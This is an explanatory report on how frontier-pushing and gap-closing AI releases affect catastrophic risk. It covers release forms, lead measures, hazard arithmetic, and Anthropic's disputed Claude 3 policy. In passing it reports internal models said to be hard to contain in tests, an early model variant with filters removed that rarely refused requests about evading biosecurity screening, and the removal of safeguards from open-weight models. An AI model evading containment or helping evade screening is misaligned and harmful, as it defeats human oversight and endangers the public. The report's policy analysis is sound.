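# Frontier-Pushing and Gap-Closing AI Releases: How Each Affects Catastrophic Risk

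## AI releases, leads and races: the background

An AI developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. A frontier-pushing release raises the best available capability above what it would otherwise have been at that date. A gap-closing release brings a trailing developer closer to the leader without raising the best available capability. Either kind may increase the risk of a catastrophe. Frontier-pushing releases could bring dangerous abilities before safety research and society are ready for them, while gap-closing releases could lead developers who see a rival close by to hurry or spend less on safety.

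### From training to release

This report concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. There are few of them, partly because of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-initiated assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The law places heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that roughly five to eight developers are in this group, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google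 DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Because the legal definition depends on the amount of computation used in training, a company can meet it and still be well behind the best. Below, "leader" means the developer at the frontier, and "follower" means a developer behind it that is trying to catch up.

Building a model takes several stages, which often overlap. Developers collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns general patterns from those data. In post-training, staff fine-tune the model on chosen examples and reward it for good outputs, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests, before the company puts the system to use.

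A working model exists for some time before outsiders can use it, and part of that time goes on testing. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4 (*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a more recent case, an outside check of OpenAI's current flagship for biological misuse. The testers got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered their final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. They found that an early variant, with the surrounding filters switched off, rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. (Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.) The 22 days from access to release cover only one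 group's outside testing, so they aren't directly comparable with the six months for GPT-4, but they show how little time an outside tester may have.

Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated the day of release, covers training data, OpenAI's own use of the model, safeguards, and the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates these abilities against its own thresholds. It judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). No model it had previously released to outsiders met the "High" threshold for self-improvement. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the day they deploy a new frontier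 model, but lets them decide whether to release it.

### Forms of release

At one extreme, a company keeps a model for internal use only, which is not strictly a release but can matter as much as one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates models that do privileged work inside the company from models that are merely unreleased. A model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, can shape its successors. The main concerns about a merely unreleased model are that outsiders can hardly judge what it can do or what would follow if someone stole it. Safety rules may also be looser for internal use than for customers, though *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) offers this as speculation because so few outsiders can check. SB 53 does not count internal use as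 deployment, but it requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

Under restricted access, the developer chooses which outsiders may use the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. About 150 organisations received access, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Restricted access can also be a step towards a wider release. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses when it began a phased release in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

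General access means that anyone can use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, usually for a fee. The model stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards later or withdraw the model. When Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, it routed queries on some dangerous topics to a weaker model, which happened on average in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A release can change how capable a model is or, separately, who can use that capability. A developer can also release one model in two forms at once. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards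 and is open to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

The last form is open weights. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and an open-weight release lets anyone download and run them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from open source, which also includes the training data and code, and lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu among the developers of open-weight models. The developer gives up most of its control because it cannot recall the model, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than they could with a hosted model and run it where nobody monitors them. Decisions about training data and safety training become final once the weights are released, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends analyzing risks before development begins.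 It also recommends planning for what the model could do without its safeguards, because the difference between the guarded and unguarded model grows with scale.

### The frontier and the lead

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached. The public frontier counts only released models, while the internal frontier also includes unreleased ones and appears to be well ahead in late 2026. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can measure the gap, but some of the evidence is public. In November, a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, using a research version of Claude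 that Anthropic had not released.

Companies delay or withhold models for several reasons. Testing takes time, as the GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 cases show. Some models may never pass. Many of the employees in Mills's account no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely, and the two companies have debated keeping future ones for internal use. There are also commercial motives. A company that withholds a strong model can use it to speed up its own research, and it prevents rivals from using distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Of 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is tiny. Participants also named pressures to release models, chiefly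 the need to earn money from them.

A model that a company keeps internal can still affect the AI race. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places internal use "upstream" of public release. If a company's best model helps with its research, decisions that outsiders don't see affect which products appear later, and when. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

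The lead, or gap, is how far the best developer is ahead of the next, usually given in months. One way to measure it is to take the score of a follower's model on a common test and find how much earlier the leader first released a model with that score. The result depends on the test and on what each developer has not released. Two companies whose products look equal may be months apart internally, and a follower that releases everything immediately will look closer to a cautious leader than it is.

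As of early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the leading models, and their order depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on 3 December, on a composite index built for comparisons over time. A month earlier, before Fable 5.2 was out, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reported Google's Gemini 4 Carbon one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a related index. Gemini 4 Carbon also came first, and Fable 5.2 only seventh, in the blind user votes summarised in *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), but those votes measure which answers people like and are a poor guide to capability. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI equal model scores in late November. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company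 Moonshot, is about three months behind the best public model by Raschka's measure, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. Raschka adds that the true gaps are longer if companies reached the same scores earlier in private, as they may have.

### Catastrophic risk, races and hazard

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In mass-casualty misuse, someone uses a model to kill on a large scale, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking infrastructure. SB 53's threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Much of the argument over releases concerns far larger events, up to the death of most of humanity.

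Both kinds of event are also near-term concerns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Its experts judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. But they used evidence published before December 2025, and by November 2026 Mills's sources were describing internal models as difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in tests.

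People speak of an AI race when developers, or the countries behind them, each try to reach some level of capability before the others because they expect a large reward for being first or a large penalty for being late. The reward may be revenue, military advantage or a say in how the technology develops. A race can happen without a fixed end point or any ill will. A company may want to go slowly but fear that a less careful rival would then overtake it. How strongly a close rival affects a developer's care for safety is an open empirical question.

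To compare risks that build up over time, it helps to work with hazard: the chance of catastrophe in a given month, provided that none has happened yet. Suppose the hazard is h₁ in the first month, h₂ in the second, and so on for n months. The chance of coming through the whole period unharmed is the product

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

When the hazards are small, each factor 1 − h is very nearly e^(−h). Multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents, so the product is close to e^(−H), where H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ is the cumulative hazard. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is then

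P = 1 − e^(−H).

With an illustrative hazard of 1% a month for 22 months, the cumulative hazard H is 0.22, and the probability of catastrophe P is 1 − e^(−0.22), or about 20%. Using the sum of 22% as the probability would be slightly too high, because a catastrophe in one month rules out a first catastrophe in any later month. The difference is small when H is small (H = 0.02 gives P = 1.98%) but grows with H (H = 1 gives P = 63%). The same added hazard therefore raises the probability less when the cumulative hazard is already high. Adding 0.02 to H raises P by about 1.6 percentage points when H is 0.22, but by only about 0.7 points when H is 1.

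This sum covers both worries about releases. If a dangerous capability arrives earlier but safety work is not ready for it any sooner, the sum includes more months of hazard. If developers take less care because a rival is close, the hazard in each month rises. A release can do both, and some releases may do neither. Does a release do more harm by bringing dangerous capabilities sooner, or by putting more developers close together?

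## Telling the two kinds of release apart

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions of "frontier" based on relative capability, risk and training compute, and finds no general agreement on any of them. Some definitions cover a range of strong models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, includes every general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind, so it counts as frontier under this definition even though its release did not raise the highest level of capability available. Sorting releases by their effect on the frontier requires defining the frontier as that highest level rather than as a range.

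Let F be the score of the most capable model available on a given date, and let G be the leader's best score minus the best score of the next developer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how outdated the models in academic AI research are, works in a similar way. Its frontier is the highest-scoring model publicly or commercially available on the date of an academic evaluation, and its gap is the number of points between that model and the one the academics used. A release then has two effects:

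ΔF = F with the release − F without it

ΔG = G with the release − G without it

A frontier-pushing release has a positive ΔF. A gap-closing release has a ΔF of zero and brings a follower nearer to the leader, which usually makes ΔG negative. A release that raises F and also reduces G is frontier-pushing, but an estimate of its risk must also include the effect of closer competition.

### Three labs

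Suppose lab A's model is at 100, lab B's is at 94 and lab C's is at 80, so F is 100 and G is 6. Suppose for now that no other release is on the way, so the situation before a release is the same as it would have been without that release.

| Release | Scores afterwards (A, B, C) | F before → after | G before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves to 106 | 106, 94, 80 | 100 → 106 | 6 → 12 |
| B moves to 99 | 100, 99, 80 | 100 → 100 | 6 → 1 |
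| B moves to 103 | 100, 103, 80 | 100 → 103 | 6 → 3 |
| C moves to 94 | 100, 94, 94 | 100 → 100 | 6 → 6 |

A's move to 106 pushes the frontier and doubles its lead. B's move to 99 is a clear case of gap-closing, because the best model is no better than before but A has lost almost all of its lead.

B's jump to 103 is both frontier-pushing and gap-closing, because F rises by 3 points and G falls by 3. A goes from 6 points ahead to 3 points behind. If B's new score is s, G becomes the distance between s and 100, so overtaking A narrows the gap as long as s is below 106. A jump to 110 would widen the gap to 10, with B in front.

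C's move to 94 is a gap-closing release, since it cuts C's distance from the leader from 20 points to 6, but G stays at 6 because B was already there. A now has two rivals 6 points behind instead of one. To capture this change, it helps to report a second figure with G, such as the number of followers within 6 points of the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found this kind of crowding in practice, with more and more developers close together at the top.

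Converting a gap from points to months requires assuming a pace of progress. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the frontier on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 6 points is about five months, and a gap of 1 point is less than four weeks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two ways to count the months. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader had the follower's present score. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. If A gains 14 points a year and B, 6 points behind, gains 10, B is five months behind looking back but needs about seven months to reach A's present score of 100. *Frontier Lag* uses points instead, because a small, cheap model can be new but weak, so its release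 date doesn't show how capable it is.

The choice of benchmark can also change the conclusion. scaling01 put Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 flagship, 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index.

### What would have happened anyway

Comparing the public frontier the day before and the day after a release overstates the release's effect when rivals have comparable models on the way. Suppose A releases its 106 model on 1 January, and B would release an equally good one on 1 March whatever A did. The before-and-after difference is 6 points, which is a whole generation in this example and about five months of progress at Epoch AI's pace. But the public would have had a 106 model on 1 March anyway, so ΔF is 6 for two months and zero after that. A moved the public frontier forward by two counterfactual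 months.

The release's effect on G changes sign in March. In January and February, A leads by 12 points instead of 6. From March, A and B are level at 106. If A had stayed at 100, B would have been 6 points ahead, so the release now makes the gap 6 points smaller.

Anthropic's major releases in 2026 have come an average of 29 days apart and OpenAI's 35 days apart, according to *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026). Together, the two companies put out a major release about every 16 days. That interval is not an estimate of counterfactual months, because not every release matches the other company's best model. Still, anyone who credits a single release with advancing the public frontier by half a year should explain why no rival would have got there sooner.

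Kimi K3 shows how hard the comparison is. A few days after Moonshot released it, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 to top the Artificial Analysis index, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). If Anthropic had already planned that date, Moonshot closed part of a gap that was about to reopen. If Anthropic released Opus 5 early in response, K3 also raised F for a while, even though K3 was not the best model. Some commentators suspect that American companies hold back finished models for such moments. The sequence fits that suspicion, but no public evidence confirms it.

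Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so an estimate of how much earlier it made a capability available should be a range or an average. If a rival was equally likely to have matched the model after two months or after eight, the expected figure is five months. That figure applies only to one level of capability. Research, chip deliveries and training runs continue whether or not a finished model is on sale, so releasing one model five months early need not bring every later model forward by five months.

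The test has a further limit when several developers act at once. If A and B each release a 106 model in the same week, each release has almost no effect by itself, because F would still reach 106 within days without it. Each company can truthfully say that the other would have raised the frontier anyway, but F would have stayed at 100 if neither had released its model. Testing one release at a time suits a developer that is deciding alone. For a law or an agreement that binds all the leading developers, the right comparison is with a world in which none of them makes the release.

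### One skill or many

A single score can hide large differences between skills. Raman and colleagues measure capability separately for each skill, such as mathematics, coding or science. They found that developers improve most in the skills where they trail their competitors, but that they also keep some strengths of their own. On this view, each skill has its own leader and its own values of F and G.

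Kimi K3's results varied widely by skill. According to scaling01, it beat all other models at designing web pages and matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. In advanced mathematics it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3 therefore pushed the frontier in one skill, reached it in another and fell short of it in a third. Classifying the whole release as "frontier-pushing" or "gap-closing" requires deciding how much each skill matters, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

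Dangerous skills deserve the most weight when assessing catastrophic risk. Suppose that lab C, at 80 overall, releases a specialised model that scores 105 in biology, where the previous best was 98. The overall F and G do not change, but the biology frontier rises by 7 points. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that its definition could miss such a system, because a model trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general tests. Conversely, a commenter in *Does Claude-3 push capabilities?*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's Claude 3, argued that a model can lead on published benchmarks while adding almost nothing to the risk of an existential catastrophe. Developers' own figures may not show whether a model has dangerous skills. For example, Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, none of which covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

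### Available to whom, and at what price

Cutting a model's price without changing its capability changes neither F nor G. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of how models lose commercial value, also separates a model's capability, which is fixed, from its list price, which the developer may change several times.

But cheap attempts can partly make up for a model's lack of skill. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts, and a user can afford one attempt. If the price falls to a tenth, the same money buys ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. (The user must be able to recognise the success, which is easy for a working computer exploit and much harder for a biological protocol.) The price cut doesn't help a government that could already afford a thousand attempts. F must therefore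 be defined for a given budget. People usually use "the frontier" to mean the best result at any price, which a price cut can't change.

Releasing open weights that match a closed model also leaves F unchanged, but it narrows the gap. If B released open weights at 100, G would fall from 6 to zero. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has open weights and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on three benchmarks listed by State of AI. Customers respond to such matches, whether or not the weights are open. In the data behind *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, an incumbent model's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model. The rival may not have caused the whole fall, since several releases can land in the same weeks.

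Whether F stays the same depends on who wants to use the model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calls 23 of 324 open-weight models "frontier-pushing", meaning that each beat every earlier open-weight model. In every case, a proprietary model had reached the same level between two and almost ten months earlier. So none of the 23 raised F if F covers all models, but all of them raised it for people who want to run a model on their own computers.

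This matters most for misuse. An open-weight model may tie with a hosted one on a benchmark and still offer a criminal much more help, because users can remove its safeguards. An open-weight release that only matches a closed model may therefore push the frontier of dangerous capability that criminals can use.

Restricted access splits F in the opposite direction, raising it only for the selected users who can reach the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyzes this choice as a game between a defender and an adversary. A public release gives the new model to both, while an early release to defenders leaves the adversary one generation behind. In calculations covering five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, raising both sides' capability together increased attacks and brought no net gain in welfare. Giving the defender a better model than the adversary helped, because the defender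 could start building protection before the adversary was ready to attack.

The gap in that game is between users and G is between developers, but they are connected because the defenders' head start ends when any developer sells an equally good model to everyone. Defenders may have six months if the next developer is six months behind, but only three weeks if it is three weeks behind, however carefully the leader chooses its first customers.

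The selected users also include the developer's own staff. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued that if the company with the best model wants AI progress to slow down, it should make sure it can't use that model itself. He said Anthropic's decision to use its top model for its own frontier research has two separate results, an advancing frontier and a growing imbalance of power, which correspond fairly closely to rises in F and G. Howard overstated his case when he said that the frontier stops "by definition" if the top company goes without its model, since people can still do research with weaker ones. But his argument does show that a developer can change both F and G without giving any outsider access.

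### A rival's unreleased model

Suppose that B releases its 103 model while A has an unreleased one at 112. The public frontier rises from 100 to 103 and the public gap narrows from 6 to 3. The internal frontier stays at 112. Since B's model existed before B released it, the internal gap was 9 points the day before and is still 9 points the day after. In general the internal frontier moves when a developer finishes a better model, and releasing that model moves only the public one. (A release may still affect the internal frontier later, through the revenue it earns or what rivals learn from it.)

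Which frontier matters depends on the danger. The public frontier matters for misuse by customers, while the internal one matters for theft of a model or loss of control inside a company. Outsiders see only a little of the internal frontier. For example, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss a chart in which OpenAI included one internal model alongside its released models. scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to catch up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models.

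A delay before release also lets a leader pull ahead unseen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) formally models pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. In the model, rivals see a firm's internal capability only after a lag. If the lag is three months, a firm that secretly gains one point a month on its rival would be three points further ahead before the rival could respond. A longer lag therefore makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. The model also assumes that a capability creates risk only once the firm deploys it, which simplifies the mathematics but leaves out the dangers of theft and of accidents during internal use.

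### A release that reveals a method

OpenAI's o1, which appeared in preview in September 2024, is the hardest release to classify. It was among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. On its first day it looked like an ordinary frontier-pushing release. Epoch AI gives 136.6 points to o1-mini, the small version from September, and 142.7 to the full o1, which followed in December. Google was the next company to set a record among reasoning models, with 144.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025.

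The larger effect was on the pace. After the first reasoning models, the frontier rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without the method. If the field had adopted the method d months later without o1, the frontier would have risen at 6 points a year instead of 14 during those months and ended up 8d/12 points lower. For a six-month delay, that is 4 points, or about three and a half months of progress at the faster pace. If the pace is the same from then on, the difference remains, whereas in the earlier example, where B would have matched A in March, ΔF returned to zero after two months.

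This estimate is uncertain for two reasons. Epoch AI warns in a separate analysis that the speed-up may be limited to tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. The estimate also covers the effect of the method as a whole, not just the effect of releasing o1. OpenAI could have kept o1 internal and continued improving it, so the release added only what customers gained from using it and what other developers learned from seeing that the method worked, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

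The o1 case also shows a problem with measuring F by pretraining loss, which is how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 that developers base limits on capability partly on this measure. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good outputs. Much of the gain from reasoning models came from that later stage. GPT-4o and o3, a successor to o1, have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). If F were measured by pretraining loss, OpenAI's reasoning models would seem to have hardly moved the frontier.

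Methods also spread between companies. Fast Company Middle East reports that open-weight developers are getting faster at reproducing techniques that work in frontier models, partly because they can train an existing model further instead of building one from scratch. A leader that reveals a method may therefore widen its lead on the day of release and lose some of it over the following year, as followers apply the method to their own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledged something similar about leading in general, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". ΔF and ΔG should therefore be given for a specific date. For o1, both were probably positive in September 2024. A year later, ΔF was probably still positive, but ΔG could have been positive or negative.

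## Anthropic's early policy on catching up, and the dispute over Claude 3

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, many people who worry about AI risk accused the company of breaking a promise. They had understood that Anthropic would make only gap-closing releases, meaning that it would train models as strong as anyone's and use them for safety research, but offer them to customers only after a competitor had released something as good. Anthropic never published such a promise, and people still disagree about whether its leaders made one in private. During the dispute, both sides predicted what a frontier-pushing release would lead to, and later events bear on some of those predictions.

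### What Anthropic wrote

Anthropic set out its early policy mainly in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. The company argued that safety researchers need access to frontier models, because the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off, since research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

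Anthropic also wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This line is about publishing research, though critics later quoted it as a promise about products. The next lines come closer to a release policy. Anthropic said it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and gave Claude as its example. It had trained the first version in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, because the gap between Claude and the "public state of the art" had narrowed.

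That wording suggests that Claude was still a little ahead. A commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the document, read it this way and was puzzled, because an Anthropic employee had recently said that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. If Claude was ahead, then even this cautious release pushed the public frontier slightly. Any lead can't have lasted long, since OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 six days after Anthropic published the document.

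Anthropic probably gave up a good deal of investment and publicity by holding Claude back in 2022. OpenAI gained both when it released ChatGPT that November. A paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discusses such choices as "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it failed to follow through. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper while on OpenAI's board, praised Anthropic for waiting until another company had a similar product. She thought the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

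It is less clear whether the delay slowed anyone down. It could work only if rivals didn't know what Claude could do, or at least weren't spurred on by it. One commenter in the same forum discussion believed that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude, and guessed there was a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. Another participant ranked a developer's options by how much they speed up the field, from least to most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors learn about, demonstrating it publicly, and selling it. If the rumour is right, Anthropic's choice in 2022 was in the middle of that list, so by this ranking it sped up the field less than selling Claude would have.

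### What people remember being told

The evidence for a stricter policy comes from private conversations. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described one in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, the main forum thread about the release. Gwern had talked with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in late October 2022, and came away believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only "second-best models", waiting for someone else to advance the public frontier before catching up.

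Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly had a similar impression. The June 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that Amodei led him to believe Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's original statement is no longer online, though another forum member reports having read it. A critic of Anthropic later said that Nishad Singh, another early investor, had the same understanding, but Singh has not confirmed this publicly.

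Amodei's public remarks were vaguer. In a 2023 interview he said that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it did not cause the acceleration that followed ChatGPT, and that it had since done a lot to "stay on the frontier". On another podcast he said that companies shouldn't race ahead, and that safety work should use models "reasonably close to state of the art". Neither remark rules out releasing the best model, though someone who already believed Anthropic had the policy could read it into them.

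Gwern pointed out that Anthropic's first two public models fit the supposed policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4. This is weak evidence for the policy, because a company that couldn't match OpenAI would have released the same models.

There is also evidence that Anthropic made no such promise. An Anthropic employee wrote in the thread that, when trying to understand the company's strategy before joining, they never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. The strategy had seemed to them more like thinking carefully about when to release. Another forum user asked Anthropic directly whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the user, Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. This, too, is one person's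 report of a conversation, and the user doesn't say who answered. What Anthropic said after the release may differ from what Amodei told people in 2022. The answer also undercuts some defenders' argument that Claude 3 was no better than what OpenAI already sold.

Anthropic's pitch to investors is harder to reconcile with staying second. A leaked version predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern thought both messages could be sincere, because a company can train a model far ahead of its competitors' without releasing it. Two such companies could deter newcomers by holding improvements in reserve, as Intel and AMD did with processors. Another participant found it hard to believe that anyone would ask investors for billions while promising never to sell a substantially better product than the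 main competitor. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised tens of billions while telling investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The dates may explain part of the disagreement. Gwern's conversation took place about a month before ChatGPT appeared, when Anthropic had little to lose by waiting. One participant suggested that until 2022 Anthropic did mean to avoid pushing the frontier, but changed its mind once competition intensified. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties further scaling to the safety measures in place, whatever rivals have released. It doesn't require Anthropic to stay behind them. If this account is right, Gwern and the employee could both be reporting accurately, and the fair complaint is that Anthropic let people keep believing in a policy it had dropped. Moskovitz's conversation is harder to fit into this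 timeline because its date isn't public.

Some participants thought nobody should have relied on the promise, since hardly any company with billions in outside investment could keep it. Others replied that it had looked more plausible when Anthropic was young and the commercial stakes were small. CSET's paper helps explain why a private assurance is so weak. One kind of costly signal is "tying hands", where someone makes a commitment in front of an audience that can punish them for breaking it. Amodei's listeners in 2022 had nothing in writing and later disagreed about what he had said.

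### Did Claude 3 push the frontier?

Claude 3 came in three sizes: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), the company offered them through its own services and Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, so the release affected the public frontier. In its announcement, Anthropic said Opus beat its peers on most common benchmarks and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence".

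Most of the comparisons were with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. OpenAI had since released a stronger version, GPT-4 Turbo, and *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* found that it beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores. Opus was probably ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had yet published a GPQA score for GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo. One participant tested the models on 267 word puzzles from the *New York Times*. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3 and the next best model 17.7. By these scores, Claude 3 was a large gap-closing release.

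People who used the model were more impressed. Willison (2024) wrote on the day of release that no other group's model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since it came out, though he was relying on Anthropic's own scores against the older version of GPT-4. One commenter had said that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier, but after using it instead of GPT-4 for a day, found it noticeably better at coding and mathematics. The commenter stood by the original judgement but now thought Opus advanced the frontier "at least a little". Later in March, Opus narrowly overtook GPT-4 Turbo in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on blind user votes.

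Opus was more expensive than GPT-4 Turbo. Willison lists it at $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $75 per million of output, against $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. A job with a million tokens of each would have cost $90 with Opus and $40 with GPT-4 Turbo. For a user with a fixed budget, Opus therefore had to be considerably better on each attempt to count as an advance.

The evidence suggests that Claude 3 pushed the public frontier slightly in a few skills and reached it in most others. The lead was brief, because OpenAI released an improved GPT-4 Turbo in April and GPT-4o on 13 May, ten weeks after Claude 3. GPT-4o matched or beat Opus on most of the benchmarks OpenAI published. If OpenAI would have released these models on the same dates regardless, Claude 3 made its level of capability available at most ten weeks early.

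Anthropic's honesty was still in question despite this small effect. One critic in the thread argued that Anthropic had misled people, either by announcing Claude 3 as better than its peers when it wasn't, or by releasing a better model after leading people to think it wouldn't. The critic worried about Anthropic's other safety commitments, because where those are loosely worded, they also depend on the company keeping to their spirit.

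### Did it hurry OpenAI?

Critics expected the main harm to come from OpenAI's reaction. One commentator wrote that OpenAI was now under much more pressure to quickly release GPT-5, or at least an intermediate model, to regain prestige and market share.

Another forum post examined this prediction by supposing that OpenAI releases its next model three months sooner because of Claude 3. OpenAI would have to save those months in initial training, later fine-tuning, safety testing, or product development. Since it would need to beat Claude 3, it could hardly shorten the first two, but it could shorten safety testing. The author did not expect GPT-5 to be catastrophically dangerous, but feared that shortening its testing could set a precedent for later models that were. The author thought OpenAI was unlikely to change its schedule at all, and somewhat more likely to invest less in alignment research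 (work on making AI systems do what people intend) than it would have with a larger lead.

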